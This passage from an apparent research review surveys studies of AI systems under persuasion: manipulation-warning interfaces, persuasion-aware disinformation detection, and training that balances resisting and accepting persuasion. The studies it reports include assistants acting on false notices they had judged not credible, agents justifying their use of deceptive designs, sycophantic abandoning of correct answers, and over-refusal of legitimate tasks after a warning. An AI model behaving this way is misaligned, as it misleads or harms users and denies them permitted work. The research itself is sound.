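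About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, an interface that warned them after the agent's third reply that the agent could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM tagged each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. When participants clicked on a tagged reply, DISARM highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, and explained how it might influence them and the hidden motive behind it.

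Beliefs moved 15.3 points toward the agent's goal in the ordinary chat and 3.3 points with DISARM. After adjusting for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). This is a larger reduction than a warning or intent disclosure produced in the political experiments, but the comparison is weak evidence about the value of naming tactics. The agent's goals were harmful, so its advice may have been easier to reject once people looked at it closely. DISARM also revealed the agent's motives and warned people about manipulation in general. No group received only the warning, so the experiment can't show whether the tags and explanations added to the effect.

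Participants rarely used their new knowledge to confront the agent. They challenged its motives in only 4.6% of their messages, disputed the substance of its advice in 28.4%, and didn't resist at all in 40.5%. People who resisted less tended to be persuaded more, although the correlation doesn't establish which came first.

DISARM also has a practical weakness. Its interface read the tactic tags from a plan the agent had to make before writing each reply, and a real manipulator wouldn't supply one. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text of 100 replies, they agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). A language model's labels barely matched theirs, with kappas between 0.01 and 0.11. A browser tool that protects people in this way would need a much better detector.

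### Giving a model definitions of the tactics

Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2025), in *PCoT*, used a language model's analysis of persuasion for a different purpose, detecting disinformation. They define disinformation as false or misleading information that someone spreads deliberately to cause public harm or make a profit. Their method, Persuasion-Augmented Chain of Thought (PCoT), has the same model read a text twice:

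analysis = M(text, role, definitions of six strategies, instructions)

verdict = M(text, role, analysis, instructions)

Here M is the language model, and "role" describes the part it should play. In the first stage, the model decides whether each strategy is present and explains why. In the second, it rereads the text with this analysis and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the text contains disinformation.

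Suppose the text is this invented letter to a local newspaper: "The so-called experts behind the driving charge have never run a shop. Three shops on Mill Street have closed since it began, so the charge is killing our town. Tell the council to scrap this robbery." The first stage might produce the following.

| Strategy | Definition | Present? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | Targets a person or group instead of the topic | Yes | Dismisses the experts for never having run a shop |
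| Justification | Supports a statement with a reason or an appeal | Yes | Offers the closures as proof of harm |
| Simplification | Reduces a problem to too few causes, consequences or choices | Yes | Blames the closures on the charge alone |
| Distraction | Draws attention away from the main topic | No | Stays on the driving charge |
| Call | Urges the reader to act or think in a certain way | Yes | Asks readers to contact the council |
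| Manipulative wording | Uses loaded, confusing or exaggerated language | Yes | "Killing our town" and "robbery" |

In the second stage, with five of the six strategies marked, the model might well answer yes. But neither stage checks whether the shops closed. If the shops did close and the writer is an angry shopkeeper, the letter is one-sided opinion and the yes is a false alarm. If someone had invented the closures and reported them in the flat style of a council bulletin, the model would have found little to mark and might have missed the lie.

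### How well PCoT works, and why

Modzelewski and colleagues tested PCoT with five models, including GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3 Haiku, on samples from five datasets. Two of the datasets were new collections of articles published after the models' training cutoffs. The researchers scored the results with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of flagged texts that are disinformation with the share of disinformation that gets flagged.

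| Texts | Ordinary prompts | PCoT | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.711 | 0.815 | 15% |
| News articles | 0.715 | 0.842 | 18% |
| Social-media posts | 0.700 | 0.758 | 8% |
| Articles newer than the training data | 0.721 | 0.838 | 16% |

The researchers attribute the smaller gain on posts to their shorter length, since a long article has room for more persuasive strategies. The topic may also matter, because the posts came from collections about COVID-19, while the articles covered a wider range of subjects.

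Definitions helped the models recognise strategies. On 536 news articles that people had labelled, the models' average first-stage F1 score was 0.722 with definitions of the strategies and the specific techniques under each, and 0.664 with only the strategies' names. Asking about all six strategies together also worked better than asking about one at a time (0.689).

However, most of the improvement in spotting disinformation doesn't seem to come from knowing the tactics. Modzelewski and colleagues also tested a version that defined persuasion in general terms without mentioning any strategies. It averaged 0.791 across the five models, compared with 0.711 for ordinary prompts and 0.815 for full PCoT. About three-quarters of the gain therefore came from asking the model to think about persuasion at all, or just from letting it analyse the text before answering. Replacing the first stage with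 an equally long analysis of something irrelevant, such as the text's grammar, would help separate these explanations.

The models found at least one strategy in 92% of the disinformation, but also in 72% of the credible texts. Persuasion alone is therefore a very weak sign of disinformation. Suppose 100 of 1,000 articles are disinformation. A filter that flagged every article with at least one strategy would flag 92 of them, along with 648 of the 900 credible articles. Only 12% of its flags would be correct, compared with 10% if it flagged articles at random.

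PCoT is less crude than this, because the model rereads the text and can consider which strategies it found. Attacks on reputation, simplification, distraction and manipulative wording were more common in disinformation than in honest text. Justification and calls to action were about equally common in both, which makes sense because an honest health article may also cite a doctor and urge people to get vaccinated.

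Even so, false alarms would probably be a bigger problem in ordinary use than in these tests. Disinformation made up about a third of the two new collections, and it probably makes up much less of an ordinary news feed. When disinformation is rare, wrongly flagging even a small share of credible articles can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

PCoT also struggles to detect disinformation that uses no obvious persuasion. Its average F1 was 0.847 on texts where the models had found a persuasion strategy and 0.392 where they had found none. Part of that gap is statistical, since F1 tends to be lower when there is less disinformation to find. But false statements in neutral language are also hard to catch without checking the facts.

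### Can models recognise tactics reliably?

More recent tests suggest that models still recognise some tactics much better than others. *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026) covered models up to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most did well on loaded language and name-calling but struggled with clichés, bandwagon appeals and false either-or choices. Readers can often spot a loaded word on its own, but to spot a false choice they need to know which options the writer has left out.

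*A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) tested models on six broad strategies, one sentence at a time and without training examples, and found moderate performance in every language. Finer distinctions are harder, as shown by *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026), which describes a tool that highlights persuasive sentences for readers. The tool's classifier distinguishes 23 techniques, but its average F1 across techniques in nine languages was only 0.24, so a reader who relied on it would see many wrong or missing labels. None of these results covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

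Another approach is to predict whether a message will persuade, without naming its tactics. Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, used posts from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions and mark the replies that succeed. For each post, the researchers took one successful reply and one unsuccessful reply on similar content. Their method had three steps:

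1. A language model rated both replies on eight features from psychological research, such as how interesting, shareable and truthful they seemed.
2. A statistical model, fitted to earlier experiments with people, turned these ratings into an estimate of how far each reply would move someone's belief.
3. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, used the ratings and the estimate to classify each reply as successful or unsuccessful.

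The method identified the more persuasive reply 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the language model, compared with 57% to 65% when the researchers asked the same models directly. The most useful features included how influential, shareable and "interesting if true" a reply seemed. Apparent truthfulness was among the least useful, although Hoang and colleagues suggest that replies on this forum may not vary much in accuracy.

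Such a model could help researchers find influential messages, but it would make a poor warning system. A reply can change someone's mind because it is manipulative or because it is right, and the prediction doesn't show which.

### Does spotting a tactic make a model less swayed?

A model may still act on a text that it labels as manipulative. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models 196 false notices, each with a genuine counterpart. Some of the false notices were requests for passwords or payments, while others were about false changes to schedules, places or procedures. The model first rated the notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked it to act on the notice with simulated tools, such as a calendar or a payment system.

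Depending on the model, the assistants still carried out the harmful action on 27% to 99% of the notices they had rated 3 or lower, partly because the user had directly asked for it. When the user forwarded the notice and asked the assistant to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell by almost half, but so did correct actions on genuine notices. An assistant also cannot check whether a meeting has really moved, so obeying the user is more defensible in that case than with a suspicious payment. Gemini 3.6 Flash seemed to make this distinction, refusing every false request for a password or payment but acting on 48% of the other false requests.

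The researchers then compared a short warning with a "prebunk", which added examples of misleading messages and explained what was wrong with them. A prebunk is closer to teaching a model the tactics than a warning is. As a control, the second column shows results with an unrelated message of similar length.

| Model | Acted on false notices, unrelated message | With warning | With prebunk | Acted on genuine notices, no warning | With warning |
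|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 53% | 63% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79% | 82% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 73% | 52% | 57% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 7% | 11% | 89% | 48% |

The warning reliably reduced harmful actions in four of the five models, and the prebunk did no better in any of them, even though its examples were in the same style as the false notices. Gemini was already the least likely to act on false notices, and the warning made it even less likely to do so, but Gemini also stopped doing nearly half of the legitimate tasks it had done before. Gemma 2 27B had a better balance, with a large drop in harmful actions and a small one in legitimate tasks.

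Just asking for a credibility rating also reduced harmful actions, which rose by 15 percentage points on average when Kanaan and colleagues left that question out. This fits the finding that PCoT gained most of its advantage without naming any strategies. In both cases, having to assess a message first seems to matter more than knowing the names of its tactics.

Agents using websites show a similar gap between recognition and action. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that agents often avoided manipulative designs without recognising them, but rarely avoided those they did recognise if doing so took extra effort. Cuvin and colleagues gave agents definitions of deceptive designs and a warning about them. In some cases, agents identified the deceptive element in their written reasoning and then justified using it anyway.

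Instructions to disregard persuasion tactics have also had mixed results. Zhao and colleagues had some success with their prompt to look for misleading statements. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), a model grading maths solutions gave higher marks to those containing persuasive language. Telling it to ignore such language partly reduced the effect of appeals to pity and consistency, but didn't work for appeals to shared identity or reciprocity. Asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to make the bias worse, because the persuasive language became part of the grader's justification.

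None of these experiments isolates the effect of knowing the tactic. A better test would give a model the same persuasive message with either a correct list of the tactics used in it or an equally long note about its grammar. Some messages would contain strong arguments and others weak ones. If knowing the tactics helps, the list should make the model harder to persuade with weak arguments but not with strong ones.

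## Can a model learn to accept good arguments and resist bad ones?

Warning a model about persuasion can also make it less likely to accept genuine messages, as Kanaan and colleagues found with Gemini 3.6 Flash. Training a model to handle persuasion carries the same risk, so researchers need to measure both how often it abandons a right answer under pressure and how often it keeps a wrong answer after being corrected.

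Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Someone then challenges every answer, arguing for a wrong answer when the model was right and the right answer when it was wrong.

| Model | Right answers kept | Corrections accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always resists | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60% |
| Always yields | 0 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 40% |
| Keeps 80% of right answers, accepts 60% of corrections | 48 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 72% |

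In general:

final accuracy = a(1 − k) + (1 − a)c

Here a is the initial accuracy, k is the share of right answers the model abandons, and c is the share of corrections it accepts. Lee (2026) points out in *Room to Reconsider* that challenges raise accuracy only if a is below c/(c + k). For the third model, that threshold is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. If the same model had started with 90 right answers out of 100, it would have kept 72 of them and corrected 6 wrong ones, ending with 78. So challenges can help a model on hard questions and hurt it on easy ones, even if k and c stay the same.

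### Persuasion-balanced training

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, introduced a method that trains for both abilities at once. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, generate the training data by discussing trivia questions:

1. Each model answers the question without seeing the other's answer. Otherwise the second model tends to copy the first.
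2. The models take turns as persuader and persuadee, for up to four turns in total. The persuader writes separate replies that appeal to logic, emotion and credibility, while the persuadee writes one accepting reply and one resistant reply. Each reply starts its own branch of the conversation, and a branch ends when the models agree.
3. Software gives each reply a point if its answer is correct, plus all the points of the replies that follow from it.
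4. The software compares alternative replies to the same message. If they give different answers, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred reply and the other the rejected one.

In the published example, the right answer is Shirley Bassey and one agent argues for Paul McCartney. If the other agent insists on Bassey, its reply leads to two more correct answers and scores 1 + 2 = 3. If it gives in, the branch ends with both agents wrong and the reply scores 0. Because points add up along every branch, replies that prolong a discussion have more chances to score. This may be one reason the data contained more examples of resistance than of acceptance. The researchers discarded some resistance examples to balance the two.

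They then trained models on these pairs, first by imitating the preferred replies and then by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO increases this quantity:

log(p(w) / p₀(w)) − log(p(l) / p₀(l))

Here w is the preferred reply, l is the rejected one, p is the probability the model currently gives a reply, and p₀ is the probability before DPO began. The quantity starts at zero and rises to log 4, or about 1.39, if training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one.

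The table shows results on new trivia discussions, half with a correct answer that was challenged and half with a wrong answer that needed correcting. In each cell, the first figure is the share of correct answers kept and the second is the share of corrections accepted.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% / 66% | 27% / 59% | 55% / 62% |
| Acceptance only | 21% / 63% | 28% / 57% | 42% / 66% |
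| Resistance only | 65% / 22% | 55% / 19% | 51% / 14% |
| Balanced | 53% / 59% | 62% / 60% | 80% / 69% |

Balanced training raised overall accuracy from 48.9% to 63.9%, averaged across the three models. Resistance-only training made the smaller models keep more right answers but reject most corrections. It didn't make the largest model more resistant, probably because some training runs taught it to refuse to answer. Acceptance-only training increased acceptance only in the largest model, which also became easier to mislead.

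In another test, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues asked the 70B model "Are you sure?" after each answer. Its accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1% without training, but barely changed with balanced training (73.2% to 73.4%). They conclude that the training eliminated flip-flopping, but accuracy could also stay stable if as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

The researchers also had the 70B model discuss questions with the weaker 8B one. Both models had already answered separately, so whichever went first was also the first to read and respond to the other's answer. Without training, the pair was 8.7 points less accurate when the stronger model went first. Balanced training for the stronger model raised the pair's average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2% and removed most of the effect of order. On commonsense reasoning questions, the gap between the two orders shrank from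 5.3 points to 0.8. The better order reached 78.5% on these questions with or without training, so training helped only in the worse order.

To find out when a trained 8B model changes its answer, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted its choices with 96% accuracy. The only reliable predictors were the probabilities the 8B model gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the messages sounded made no reliable difference.

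This is an improvement on how many assistants behave. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that most models trained as assistants gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones when a user's objection named an alternative. But a model can pick the more plausible answer without weighing the argument. None of the features measured the quality of the reasons, so a good argument for an answer the model finds implausible might still fail.

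### Training only to resist

In a January 2026 study, Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, measured how well six models resist persuasion and then tried to make them more resistant. They used 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and whether social-media posts were hateful. GPT-4o wrote logical, emotional and credibility-based arguments for the wrong answers, and a fourth kind of message just repeated the false claim. The researchers tested these messages on their own and under six conditions:

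- Source: a note attributed the message to a member of the model's own group or to someone in a supervisory role.
- Message: GPT-4o rephrased it politely or added statistics.
- Receiver: the model's standing instructions gave it low self-esteem or a confirmation bias.

Each model received up to four persuasive messages. After each one, the researchers asked the original question again and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They left this check out of the conversation so that it couldn't affect later turns. The check can detect a changed answer even when the model rejects the argument in words. A model's robustness is the share of its answers that had not changed from right to wrong after four messages.

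With no added condition, average robustness ranged from 3.5% for Llama 3.2 3B to 71.7% for GPT-4o mini. When Llama changed an answer, it did so after the first message 82.5% of the time, compared with 19.4% for GPT-4o mini. Larger models were not always more robust. Qwen 2.5 scored 49.3% with 7 billion parameters but 32.5% with 72 billion. Robustness was lowest on medical questions, averaging 18.0%.

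None of the six conditions had the same effect on every model. The low self-esteem instruction lowered GPT-4o mini's robustness by about 19 points. Attributing the message to a supervisor raised Mistral 7B's robustness on general facts from 8.9% to 27.4%, and politeness raised Llama 3.2 3B's from 4.3% to 23.5%. Both cues seem to have made the models respond more cautiously or disrupted the message, though they would normally make a message more persuasive to people.

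Asking a model to state its confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer usually made it easier to persuade. Robustness fell in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject, and Qwen 2.5 7B's score on hateful posts dropped from 61.1% to 4.9%. But Mistral's score on general facts rose from 8.9% to 45.2%. Huang and colleagues suggest that falling confidence could signal that a model is about to change its answer, but Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence generally did not fall before its answers changed.

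In the training experiment, each model was fine-tuned on 400 cases in which it had given way, then tested on 100 others. For comparison, the models were also tested without this training, with only an instruction to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments.

| Model | No defence | Instruction | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
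| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

(The instruction figures are approximate. The paper's more detailed results imply about 90% for GPT-4o mini and 62% for Mistral.)

Fine-tuning made the first three models much more robust but did little for Qwen 2.5 7B and the two Llama models. The instruction alone accounted for most of the gain in the first three. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's own service and used another technique for the rest, which may partly explain GPT-4o mini's success. The gains could also depend on the prompt, since fine-tuned Mistral scored only 51.2% when it had to state its confidence.

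The training examples seem to teach models to dismiss arguments whether or not they are manipulative. Each reply states the correct answer, names the persuader's tactic, dismisses the argument as rhetoric and repeats the answer. In one published example, the reply names the tactic as "no special persuasive tactics" but still dismisses the argument. The researchers never tested whether the trained models could still accept a correction, so a model that always refused to change its answer would have scored 100%.

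### Corrections over several turns

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can accept good arguments and resist bad ones. Its benchmark, DuET-PD, has 2,246 multiple-choice questions on academic knowledge and on safety. If a model's first answer is right, a persuader spends three turns arguing for a wrong one. If the first answer is wrong, the persuader argues for the right one.

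On the knowledge questions, nine models accepted 93% of corrections on average but abandoned 79% of their right answers. GPT-4o did better, abandoning 51%. Tan and colleagues say it kept its correct answer in only 27% of cases, but that is a share of all questions, and GPT-4o had initially answered 56% of them correctly.

By the formula above, GPT-4o's accuracy would rise from 56% to 65% if a persuader challenged every answer. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy would rise from 37% to 63%, even though it gave up nearly every right answer. It started out wrong more often than right, so yielding every time would raise its accuracy. Final accuracy alone therefore can't show how well a model tells corrections from misinformation.

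The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. For "resist" training, GPT-4o mini wrote ideal refutations of misleading messages, and Llama learned to prefer them to its original replies. "Holistic" training added replies that accepted valid corrections. The table also includes a plain instruction to be cautious, accept correct information and avoid being swayed by incorrect information.

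| Method | Knowledge: right answers abandoned | Knowledge: corrections accepted | Safety: right answers abandoned | Safety: corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Cautious instruction | 94.8% | 98.6% | 81.1% | 87.3% |
| Resist training | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Holistic training | 73.5% | 89.4% | 14.0% | 70.3% |

Holistic training worked well on safety questions, but the trained model still abandoned almost three-quarters of its right answers on knowledge questions. One likely reason is that the persuader's messages had the same form whether they were right or wrong, so the model had to judge the answers themselves. Llama may be able to recognise an unsafe answer, but it initially got only 37% of the knowledge questions right, so it often had little basis for deciding which answer to trust.

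Whether holistic or resist training works better depends on the type of question. If every answer is challenged, the formula gives holistic training a final accuracy of 66% on knowledge questions, compared with 43% for resist training. On safety questions, where both trained models started with about 90% right, holistic training ends at 84% and resist training at 90%.

### Telling evidence from pressure

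A model could also learn to respond to what an objection contains. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of reply to a model's answer. One proposed a wrong answer without evidence, and the other supplied a reference note supporting the right answer. Training models with DPO to resist the first kind often made them ignore the second. On one fact-checking dataset, it reduced the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B yielded to pressure by 33 points, but reduced the rate at which it accepted evidence by about 50 points.

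Training on both kinds of reply together reduced this trade-off, but in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, the two abilities still didn't improve together. The researchers also found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which may explain why it is hard to change one without the other. These results don't show that a model can assess evidence, because the reference notes always supported the right answer. A model could score well by trusting anything that looks like a reference note, so the test also needs misleading notes.

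Some of the apparent conflict comes from cutting the model's reply short. Lee challenged small open models by asking "Are you sure?" and varied how much the models could write before giving a final answer. With a limit of 96 tokens, Qwen3 4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The challenge gave the model no new information, so it must have corrected itself by working through the question again. Written reasoning can therefore help a model accept corrections as well as resist bad arguments.

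### How current models respond

Some current models rarely reject correct work, at least when they can check it. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models correct student solutions to engineering problems about trusses, the bar frameworks used in bridges. The student insisted the solution was wrong because friends, a professor and the textbook's answer key all disagreed with it. On problems the models had solved themselves, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the student's work 1.6% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.5% and the open-weight GLM-5.3-Flash 50%.

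Disagreement from both a professor and an answer key would be strong evidence by Bayes' rule, but a model that can redo the calculation has better evidence. All 13 models also located real errors in at least 90% of flawed solutions. However, the student asked about the flawed solutions neutrally, so the experiment doesn't show how the models respond to corrections of their own mistakes. Apostolakis and colleagues also didn't ask neutrally about correct work, so the student's insistence may not have caused some of the rejections.

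### Disputes without an answer key

All these training methods require a known correct answer. Persuasion-balanced training rewards correct answers, and DuET-PD uses the correct answer to decide whether the model should refute or accept a message. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains a single model to judge between conflicting answers, but also rewards correct final answers. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that their training might make models "stubborn" and harder to control.

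Many of the disputes in which people try to persuade each other have no reference answer. For example, none can settle whether the charity visitor's assistant should change its recommendation after hearing an argument for giving to a local theatre instead of buying malaria nets. Forecasts are easier because researchers can train on questions whose outcomes are now known. But a single outcome is weak evidence of an argument's quality, since an event with a well-supported 80% probability still fails to happen one time in five. Training would need many forecasts and would have to score the probabilities, not just whether the answers were right.

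For questions of value, researchers could at least penalise a model for changing its answer without good reason, such as when it revises a moral judgement after someone repeats a claim. They still wouldn't know which moral arguments should change its answer.

### Resistance to new tactics

It is also unclear whether a model that learns to resist one tactic will resist another. Persuasion-balanced training offers some evidence that it can. In a separate set of tests, training on trivia discussions cut the rate at which Llama 3.1 70B adopted misinformation from 61% to 23%. It also protected the model against a bare "Are you sure?", which was not one of the persuader's strategies in training. By contrast, Huang, Kwak and An trained and tested their models on the same tactics.

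Results from untrained models give less reason for confidence. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested how eleven models changed their judgements on 240 everyday moral questions when a user either stated the opposite opinion or challenged the answer without taking a side. Across the ten models in the main comparison, susceptibility to one kind of pressure was almost unrelated to susceptibility to the other (average rank correlation −0.01). GPT-5 mini's answers shifted by 38 percentage points after a stated opinion but only 5 after a mild challenge, while Claude Haiku 4.5's shifted by 13 and 22 points respectively. The correlation was stronger when models had to answer yes or no, so the difference depends partly on the answer format.

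The models also changed their answers for different reasons. On arithmetic questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to pressure by redoing the calculation, and when it did, it usually reached the right answer. When Claude Haiku 4.5 faced a stated opinion and showed no working, it switched 98% of the time. Training that rewards rechecking answers may therefore carry over to new tactics better than training a model to recognise a list of known ones, but none of these studies compares the two.
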